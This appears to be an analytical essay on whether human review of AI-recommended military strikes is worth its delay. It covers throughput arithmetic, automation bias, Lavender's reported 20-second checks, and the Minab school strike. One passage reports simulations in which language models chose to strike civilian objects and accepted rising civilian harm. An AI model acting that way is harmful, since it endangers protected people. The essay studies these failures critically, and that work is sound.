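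Other tasks in their survey range from about five bits a second, for memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so a person uses roughly one part in 100 million of that. Zheng and Meister note that people can compete evenly with software at the computer game StarCraft only when designers limit the software to a human rate of action. They write that once machines run the roads, people should stay off them for the same reason that snails should avoid highways. They were thinking of driverless cars, but Kendall's warning about the human in the loop is based on much the same gap in speed between people and machines.

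Two other neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, have challenged the figure. In a reply summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information a person handles. This is a serious objection in the case of a fighter pilot, whose hands constantly make small corrections, but it applies much less to an officer approving strikes. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument for the limit was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

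The number also depends on the method. One estimate for speech, across 17 languages, is 39 bits a second. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimated about 13 for English conversation, because its method allowed for how well the preceding words predict the next one. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, found only three or four bits a second for cognitive control, the process that selects what to attend to. The highest of these estimates is about ten times the lowest, but the difference hardly affects the comparison with computers.

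A bigger problem with applying the rate of ten bits a second to weapons is that it counts only the choices that change the outcome of a task, as Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* A short sentence can add few bits and still convey a lot, because speaker and listener already share a language and a situation. Approving a strike is an extreme case, because the choice between "fire" and "don't fire" is only one bit. At ten bits a second it would take a tenth of a second, and nobody would accept a decision made that quickly.

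The officer spends nearly all of the time taking in the evidence. A 200-word summary of the target, for example, contains about 1,000 bits, assuming five characters a word and one bit a character. Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at 28 to 45 bits a second, so the officer would need between 22 and 36 seconds to read it, before looking at a picture or asking a question. Software that cut the summary to 50 words would save three-quarters of the reading time, but it might drop a detail that would have changed the officer's mind.

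### When everything except the person speeds up

The next few calculations use invented figures to show how a person becomes a bottleneck.

Suppose a kill chain takes 20 minutes, including 2 minutes for a human decision. If software makes the other 18 minutes of work 100 times faster, the whole chain takes 2.18 minutes. The human decision still takes 2 minutes, but that is now 92 per cent of the total instead of 10 per cent. If software also made the decision 100 times faster, the chain would take only 12 seconds, so keeping a person in it makes it take about eleven times as long. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. As the rest of a process gets faster, the part that nobody can speed up takes a larger share of the total time.

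The example overstates the advantage of automation, because software cannot make a shell fly faster. If 4 of the 18 minutes are flight time, the chain takes 6.14 minutes with a person and 4.16 minutes without one. The gun crew moves every five minutes, so only the faster chain would hit the gun. But shortening the human decision from two minutes to 45 seconds would bring the total to 4.89 minutes, which is also fast enough.

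Targets rarely come one at a time, though. Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes over a target on average and can therefore handle 30 an hour. Targets arrive at random, and some reviews take longer than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time a target spends waiting and under review is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of targets the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With 24 arrivals an hour, W is a sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes, although the review itself still takes only two. With 29 arrivals it is an hour. With 30 it grows without limit, even though the reviewer can on paper handle exactly 30.

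The queue builds up before the reviewer is fully occupied because targets arrive in bunches. If no target comes for ten minutes, the reviewer sits idle and cannot save the time for later. If six then come together, the sixth has to wait for the other five. At 24 arrivals an hour, a reviewer would be busy for only 80 per cent of the shift, so a commander could easily miss the problem. At this scale, just one more reviewer working from the same queue would cut the average time from arrival to decision at 29 arrivals an hour from an hour to about 2.6 minutes.

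If the software produces 300 targets an hour, a single reviewer has 12 seconds for each and no time to rest. Keeping the two-minute review takes more than ten reviewers, because ten could handle exactly 300 an hour with no slack and would fall further and further behind. With eleven, the average target would get through in about 3.4 minutes. Keeping eleven on duty around the clock takes at least 33 people in three shifts, which a large military can find. Extra reviewers can clear a backlog of buildings, but each target still needs a full two-minute review, which is too slow for a missile that arrives in 30 seconds.

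### Maven and the number of reviewers

Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* describes Project Maven, the origin of today's Maven Smart System, as software that flagged objects in drone footage for human analysts. The software kept people formally in the loop but sent them targets at a much faster pace.

Maven reportedly processed 5,000 targets a day during the war with Iran, or 208 an hour if spread evenly. At two minutes each, about eight reviewers on duty could keep up. American forces struck about 340 targets a day, or 14 an hour, which one reviewer could manage at that pace. Two minutes is very little time to review a building that may have families in it, but even a two-hour review of every target struck would need only about 30 people on duty at a time. The time American reviewers spent on each target does not seem to be public.

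These calculations leave out much of the work, including legal advice, estimating civilian harm and finding aircraft to carry the bombs. They also assume that targets arrive steadily and stay where they are. Still, they suggest that the number of targets alone did not force the United States to choose between human review and the pace of its strikes. A military that gives its reviewers 12 seconds per target has probably decided not to pay for more reviewers, or not to wait.

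### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers who study the control of robots have a similar formula for *fan-out*, the number of vehicles that one operator can handle:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

How many vehicles one operator can supervise depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must attend to it before turning to another. If a drone can fly by itself for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can supervise eleven. If jamming cuts the neglect time to two minutes, the number falls to three.

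The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that drones need help one at a time. When two need it at once, one of them waits, and the operator also has to remember what each was doing. Later versions of the formula therefore add waiting time to the interaction time. Human approval of strikes also lengthens interaction time. If each drone needs three minutes of attention instead of one because the operator must also approve a target, one operator can supervise only four drones instead of eleven. Better autopilots lengthen neglect time, so one person can supervise more drones in transit, but they don't shorten the approval.

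### What people do when they fall behind

In September 2024, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, described how officers would probably behave when faced with more decisions than they could make. Their essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, draws on an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and Ethel wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they hide unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees none and orders the belt to go faster.

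According to Hill and Gerras, the spread of sensors, autonomous systems and networks multiplies the decisions a force must make and leaves less time for each. The people who have to decide become a bottleneck, and their delays add up because every decision depends on information that is going out of date. Officers in this position could ask for help, but everyone else would be just as busy, and military culture strongly discourages giving up, so they improvise.

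Officers may improvise by bundling decisions, approving a group of machine recommendations at once while knowing less about each. An officer who does this may still claim to be "in the loop", Hill and Gerras write, but is in practice "on the loop". Officers may also defer to the machine without making the usual checks. The essay gives the example of a user of the Israeli targeting system Lavender who spent 20 seconds on each target. Or they may change the system's settings without permission, such as by lowering the priority of some decisions, extending the deadlines for others, asking for summaries instead of details, or letting the software handle more cases alone.

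Each shortcut relieves the pressure on one officer but may cause a larger failure elsewhere. If an air-defence officer extends a deadline, another unit may fire on the assumption that the decision has already gone through. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small errors spread quickly through complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. They conclude, with regret, that machines able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable. War Room's *Beyond Intuition*, a podcast with both men, includes the starker warning that "if we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose."

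The queue formula supports the middle step of this argument, because a backlog forms once arrivals approach capacity. The claim about behaviour has weaker support, mostly a psychological theory about the discomfort people feel when their actions contradict their beliefs, and some quotations from Lavender's users. It is still plausible, since people often bundle and defer when clearing a full inbox.

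The argument is weaker where it assumes that nobody can slow the flow of targets. In missile defence the enemy controls that flow, but in an air campaign the attacker's own software supplies the targets. An Israeli officer complained that Lavender always had another 36,000 waiting, but a long list does not oblige anyone to work through it at a particular speed. A commander could have told reviewers to spend ten minutes on each name and accepted fewer strikes. Some targets would have escaped in the meantime, and that loss might have been large or small, but the commander could have weighed it.

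Hill and Gerras also treat bundling as a failure of human control, but the Pentagon's rules allow a captain to bundle every shot into one decision by switching a ship's defences to automatic. Bundling seems much less dangerous when commanders have designed and tested it beforehand than when a tired officer improvises it.

### Whether the slower decision is the better one

A delay might be worth accepting if people made better decisions than machines. Hill and Gerras challenged the belief that they do in an earlier War Room essay, *Meat Versus Machines*, which separates three things people mean by human intuition. Some mean a spiritual access to truth that a machine could never share. Hill and Gerras set this aside because no test could refute it. Others mean the gut feelings that evolution gave us. These work quickly and often well, but they evolved in a very different world and have known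 biases.

Expert intuition is harder to dismiss. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses, pilots and soldiers, and found that experienced ones recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and go straight to what worked before. They look for alternatives only if that fails a closer check. But when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of clinicians and other professionals with those of statistical formulas, the formulas did as well or better every time, even though some were very crude.

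Daniel Kahneman reconciled these findings by specifying when to trust an expert. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, the expert must have practised in it repeatedly, and feedback must come quickly and clearly. Firefighters meet these conditions fairly well, but military officers seldom do, because wars are rare and irregular and the results of a decision may not be clear for months. Hill and Gerras infer that human intuition is least reliable in the confused situations where its defenders want to keep it. They add that an officer killed by a mistake cannot learn from it, while an AI system can survive its mistakes.

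Much of this also counts against machines. Statistical formulas predict well when their designers have records of past cases and their outcomes, and Lindsay's objection to military AI was that armies have few such records. Hill and Gerras reply that recent systems can work from very few examples, which was a fair point in 2024 and is a stronger one now. But even a machine that survives its mistake can't learn from it unless somebody discovers the mistake, and after many strikes nobody does. The essay gives good reasons to doubt officers' intuition about war but doesn't show that software would do better. Its modest recommendation is to treat human superiority as a theory and test it.

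The second essay then disputes the view that a person and a machine together perform better than either alone. Hill and Gerras set out the reasoning behind this view: people and machines can each do things the other can't, so a team can do everything that either can and will therefore perform better. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a team with more abilities can still perform worse if one member slows down the other. For example, chess software gains nothing from a partner who needs a minute to agree to each move when the move has to be made within a second.

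Hill went further in September 2025, when he and Dustin Blair argued in War on the Rocks that advanced AI should shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels, even though people might be unable to understand its most decisive recommendations. If they are right, an officer who reviewed such a recommendation would lose time and catch few errors. But they are predicting what future systems will do, and the planning experiments of the past two years tested much more ordinary ones.

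### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most direct comparisons between people and software come from a US Air Force series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, software companies and military crews work together in Las Vegas for about two weeks on one small part of managing a battle. The first took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

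DASH 2, held that July, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with comparable accuracy. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. A commander who tried to look at all 6,000 in the same hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, so software like this gives people more to review unless it also discards most of its options.

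In DASH 3, held in September 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to write courses of action, meaning plans for problems such as attacking a distant target or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain also worked on the problems. The crews took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent (Henley 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). The difference in speed is so large that no reasonable correction is likely to reverse it.

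The finding on quality is less reliable because it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the Air Force did not name the companies or their models. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said the organisers had deliberately given crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most of the participants knew air operations but also had to plan for ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training.

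Both sides received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the best tool had put its data into a consistent form beforehand and rewritten the narrative parts so the software could use them, but an enemy will not supply data in that form. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

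In May 2026 the Air Force ran MASH, a larger sprint that combined tools for identifying possible actions against a target, matching weapons to them and writing the plan. Henley reported in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that, according to an Air Force captain, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before and could now do five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. The team's extra week of practice may account for a little of the gain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). A Space Force officer led a joint crew in the latest sprint. Edwards (2026) described its workload findings in September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* but gave no figures for speed or accuracy.

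DASH is strong evidence that people plan more slowly than software, but weak evidence that they must stop approving strikes, because the software saved time on preparing the decision. Suppose a commander needs two minutes to approve a plan, and the whole process takes 21 minutes with human planners and three with software. Removing the commander as well would cut it to one minute. Full automation would therefore save 20 minutes, but 18 of those come from planning, which the Air Force can automate while a person still decides.

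### Language models in Army staff exercises

AI looked much less capable in exercises at the Army War College. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that, in one exercise involving theatre army staff officers, large language models could not calculate reliably, could not really reason about geography, and lost earlier material once it no longer fitted in their working text. Staff work depends on all three abilities. A planner who cannot add up fuel or tell which side of a river a road is on will produce plans that fail, even if they produce them quickly.

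Wilcox and Metcalf describe another exercise, on 18 July 2025, in which one team used Scale AI's Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it and noticed the flaw only after half an hour of play. Even then, one member defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake. The software saved time at the start, but the team lost that time later, which is one way a person with a machine can do worse than a person alone.

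In an exercise on 1 July, Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither Donovan nor the students raised Taiwan, and a facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute Donovan's failure to a permanent inability to reason about anything without precedent in its training data. Since the students also missed Taiwan, the exercise is better evidence for the value of an experienced teacher than for a permanent limit on models. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both July exercises anecdotal.

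Newer models have probably made some of these findings out of date. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was more than a year old when the July games took place. Wilcox and Metcalf do not say which model produced the finding on calculation and geography, though they acknowledge that the technology has since advanced. The leading models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics and can write and run code to check their calculations, so weak calculation is no longer a good reason to keep them out of planning. They can also work with much longer documents. Their understanding of maps and terrain may have improved less, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the exercises with a current model.

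The choice of task probably explains much of the difference from DASH. The companies working with the Air Force built tools for one narrow function and gave them a fixed set of checked data. The War College teams gave a general-purpose chatbot an open-ended problem and expected it to identify factors nobody had mentioned. A staff in a real war would have to do both kinds of work, often on the same day.

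## What human review adds and when it becomes a formality

The Air Force's planning sprints suggest that software can take over most of the preparation for a strike. A military that also removes the final reviewer saves another minute or two but loses a check on the software's mistakes. Defenders of human control expect a good reviewer to notice when a situation differs from the data the software was trained on, recognize enemy deception, refuse an unlawful order and answer for the result. How much a democracy loses by removing reviewers depends on how often they do these things, and the record from combat is not encouraging.

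### Mistakes a person might catch

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could judge whether an attack of that size made sense, which the computer could not do. But people remember the case because it ended well, so it is weak evidence of how often an officer in his position would be right.

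Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on the more ordinary task of recognising objects. Maven was correct about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may well have closed the gap. The figures also appear to compare people and software working separately, and an analyst who sees the software's answer first may do worse than 84 per cent.

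Even if software became more accurate than human reviewers, a reviewer could still help by making different mistakes. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that researchers have found inputs that fool software but would be unlikely to fool a person. With a reviewer in place, an enemy would need a trick that works on both the software and the person.

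Language models can also make the more basic mistake of choosing a target that the law protects. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models, and all three chose to strike civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose such targets an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose them 0.90 times. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with a score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Companies have since replaced these off-the-shelf models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. A military lawyer would easily catch such an error if the plan described the target as civilian, but not if the database listed a school as a barracks.

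The reviewer can also refuse. International law does not excuse soldiers who carry out an order they know to be unlawful, and some military manuals tell them to disobey it. Engineers could program a weapon to reject certain targets, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed such an "ethical governor", but a commander willing to give an unlawful order might also switch the governor off. A government that needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate has to persuade them, which limits what it can do at home as well as abroad. Still, soldiers have carried out many atrocities on orders, so this check is probably weak except in extreme cases.

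### A Ranger platoon's mistake

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision Ray Ramos made in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and hit two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

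He concludes that machines should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea. He also thinks AI might have changed the outcome in 2009 if it had combined his sources and flagged contradictions between them.

Ramos had air support, elite soldiers and several sources of information, and he still got it wrong, so the incident doesn't show that people catch errors. A machine that received the same reports might well have fired too. The incident is better evidence that human control provides accountability, because his commander knew at once who had made the decision and could ask him why. His answer helps the next platoon only if the army learns from it, but nobody can question a weapon that way, and its designers may be unable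 to reconstruct why it fired.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that critics of autonomous weapons forget how often soldiers fail in this way. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that these critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and does what he intends. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers ever have. He also denies that the machine decides to kill, since people choose beforehand which kinds of targets it may attack.

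Heller is right that the fair comparison is with real soldiers. But he calls the machines' superiority "only a matter of time", and a commander choosing a weapon today needs to know how often current machines and soldiers make mistakes. Few such figures are public. The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that a democracy may find it easier to go to war if machines replace soldiers and fewer people die. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

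### Whether disagreement helps

Some political theorists see open disagreement as a strength of democracies. Hélène Landemore argues that groups whose members think differently tend to solve problems better, because nobody can tell in advance who will have the useful idea. In war, this suggests that people used to contradicting officials may be more willing to tell a commander that a target looks wrong. A dictatorship that punishes bad news may also train its software on reports written to please superiors. Developers can build disagreement into the software by giving officers a second model that interprets the same data differently.

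It is plausible that disagreement helps armies win battles, but there is little direct evidence for it. Democratic armies are hierarchies too, and at the Army War College one officer defended a faulty plan by saying the machine had approved it. Disagreement also takes time. It can improve a weapon's design, the rules for its use or a target list compiled over several weeks, but a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile can't debate. Disagreement also requires someone who sees things differently, and in Khowst all of Ramos's sources agreed.

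### Why reviewers defer to machines

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, because the person may defer to the machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn doesn't conclude that people should intervene more, since intervention can also be dangerous. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot should stay out of the loop during the launch but remains responsible.

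Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn measured the bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some received advice they believed came from either a human analyst or an AI, and they could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser sounded and recorded who switched.

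People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser sounded. The participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained crews. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more credulous than no course.

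Amoroso and colleagues describe several ways in which the bias could take hold in a targeting office. People tend to treat what they can see as all there is, and the machine's recommendation is on the screen while the evidence against it may take effort to find. The recommendation also anchors later judgments. Reviewers copy superiors who approve quickly. They also have an incentive to approve, because an officer who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame personally, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. Holding reviewers responsible may therefore make them less willing to reject a recommendation, unless their commanders also investigate bad approvals.

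Such trust proved deadly with the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after mistaking it for a missile that homes in on radars. The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar, without hurting anyone. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

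People supervised the system throughout, but their presence alone did not protect the aircraft. The crews also had to defend troops against real Iraqi ballistic missiles, and a crew that doubted every track would have let some of those through. Better identification equipment and better information about friendly aircraft would have helped, whereas asking the same crews to be more sceptical might not have.

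### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegations of empty review come from +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose investigations of Israel's war in Gaza relied heavily on unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. As Amoroso and colleagues summarise these reports, automation raised output "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day". One system, Lavender, marked individuals as suspected militants. A source said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The military reportedly knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong, and that some of the people wrongly identified had only loose links to militants or none.

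If those figures are right, about 100 of every 1,000 names would be errors, and reviewing all 1,000 names would take about five and a half hours. Checking that each target was male would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but it would miss every man with no links to militants. However carefully staff did this check, it could find only a small part of the errors.

The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify terrorists and has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Outsiders have not been able to test either account. Whichever is right, it is useful to distinguish, as Amoroso and colleagues do, between a shortage of time that is inherent, as when a missile is approaching, and one that commanders induce. Sources told the magazines that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, which would make the shortage in Gaza induced.

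### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The mission also concluded that US forces had acted recklessly before this strike and another on a sports centre in Lamerd (Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). The White House had claimed that all its targets were legitimate (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

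These findings cover the strike and the conduct of the forces, but not what the person who approved the target saw or how long that person looked at it. The Pentagon's own inquiry might settle this, but by late October the department had neither published it nor announced a release date. David Petraeus, the retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

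All the more specific claims come from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it for attack. They said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. EconoTimes, which relays these claims, notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

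Other accounts describe different failures. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but colleagues missed the note and the relevant computer systems did not communicate with each other. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt that the target was military. Just Security cites later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

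It matters which account is right. If no warning reached the reviewers, they could have studied the file for an hour and still approved the strike. If commanders bypassed a warning, the check worked but they overrode it. Automation bias could have contributed in either case, but nobody has yet published evidence that it caused the strike. If the Los Angeles Times account is right, Minab also shows the limits of open disagreement, because an analyst saw something different but the observation never reached anyone who could use it.

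Software could have done the check that might have saved the school. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that some personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. After the strike, the company reportedly added a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. Erfan's piece appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than the Bloomberg report it relays. Software could compare old and new images of 1,000 sites much faster than analysts could, but a person would still have to decide what to do if the new images showed a playground.

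Officials and critics describe the role of people in the campaign differently. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that the Maven team built tools to "amplify human judgment". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Their warning was about a type of decision and did not establish what anyone had checked at Minab. Former officials quoted by O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* thought that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

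American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With enough reviewers, they could still have spent two minutes reviewing each one, but finding the old note about the school would have taken longer.

### What officers say about trusting AI

There is also evidence against blind deference. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, using a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a description at once to measure how much each affects respondents' answers. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control and when there was oversight, especially international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko calls this a "tightly calibrated" set of considerations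 and says it contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

The survey is good evidence that senior officers do not want to hand everything to a machine. It is weaker evidence about how they would behave with 200 targets waiting, because it measured stated attitudes towards AI in strategic deliberations. An officer can favour human control and still approve a list of targets with little scrutiny at the end of a long shift. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that workload and incentives may do more than gullibility to turn review into a formality.

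Lushenko notes that users may also trust the software too little, and intervene so constantly that they lose its benefit. He cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. A reviewer who often overrules an accurate machine when it is right can therefore reduce accuracy as well as speed.

### Good advice that nobody can explain

A careful reviewer may also reject advice that is too clever for them to understand. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, compare future AI to General Ulysses S. Grant, who in 1863 planned to attack Vicksburg by marching deep into enemy territory without secure supply lines. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI to propose plans that are just as good but seem just as reckless to experienced officers. They argue that the more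 original a plan is, the harder it will be to understand. The software may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the plan, and officers in a battle will have no time to check.

Their remedy borrows from the artillery, which fires only when independent calculations agree. Several separately developed AIs would analyse the same problem, and the commander would receive a recommendation only if the AIs agreed. A person would step in when they disagreed. Officers would then spend their time on the doubtful cases and not need to understand every calculation.

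This could work well for routine errors, but it depends on the AIs being independent. Suppose each of three AIs is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong in only one case in 1,000. But if all three use the same database, and one record in 100 is out of date, they may all be wrong in about one case in 100. Three AIs reading the old record for the Minab school could have agreed that the school was a military site, much as Ramos's sources agreed in Khowst.

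The method also has trouble with the case that motivates it. If only one AI thought of Grant's plan, the others would disagree, and the plan would go to a human commander who didn't understand it. Sherman distrusted the plan but followed it because he knew and trusted Grant. An AI could earn similar trust through results, but it would need a record of difficult campaigns, and wars offer few chances to build one.

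### When review is worth the delay

Review pays when the errors it prevents cost more than the delay it causes. In symbols, that is

p × d × H > L

where p is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, d is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops, H is the harm done by a wrong strike, and L is the average loss from delay per recommendation. L should also include the good strikes that the reviewer mistakenly refuses, though the example below leaves these out.

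The following numbers are invented. Software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are valid. A full review stops 60 per cent of the wrong ones, or 30, but while it goes on 10 per cent of the valid targets, or 95, escape. A quick confirmation stops only 4 per cent of the wrong ones, or 2, and lets 2 per cent of the valid ones, or 19, escape. If hitting a valid target is worth 1 unit, the net benefit compared with having no review is as follows:

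| | Wrong strikes prevented | Valid targets lost | Net benefit if a wrong strike costs 2 units | If it costs 5 | If it costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 30 | 95 | −35 | +55 | +265 |
| Quick confirmation | 2 | 19 | −15 | −9 | +5 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a wrong strike counts as 5 units of harm, review as a formality is the worst of the three options, because it loses 19 valid targets and prevents almost no wrong strikes. Full review is worse if wrong strikes do very little harm, and having no review is worse if they do a great deal. But with these numbers the formality is never the best choice, because full review beats it whenever a wrong strike counts as more than about 2.7 units, and having no review beats it whenever a wrong strike counts as less than 9.5.

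The table probably makes review that is only a formality look better than it is. A commander who believes that people are checking the targets may order more strikes or accept less reliable software, and an officer who approved a bad target in 20 seconds takes the blame for a decision that nobody really made. The calculation also weighs civilian deaths against military gains, which the law allows only within limits. Whatever the result, an attacker must take feasible precautions to verify targets.

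The result depends heavily on the kind of target. L can be the loss of a whole ship when missiles are approaching, but it is close to zero for most buildings. The school at Minab had stood behind its new walls for years, so spending one more day comparing photographs would probably have done little harm.

The hardest number to know is d, the share of errors that reviewers stop. Airport security services estimate something similar by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays their staff examine. A military could add known false targets to the review queue, with a safeguard so that nobody strikes them, and count how many its reviewers reject.

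## Whether rivals would let machines decide

The time that people spend reviewing targets helps an opponent only if its own weapons attack without human review. The argument's fourth premise is that rivals will allow this, or that democracies believe they will.

### A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory can show when a belief like this matters. Suppose two hostile states must each choose, before a war, whether their weapons will wait for human approval. The scores below are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with a state's own score first and its rival's second.

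| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep human control | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Only this state delegates | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Only the rival delegates | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Both delegate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

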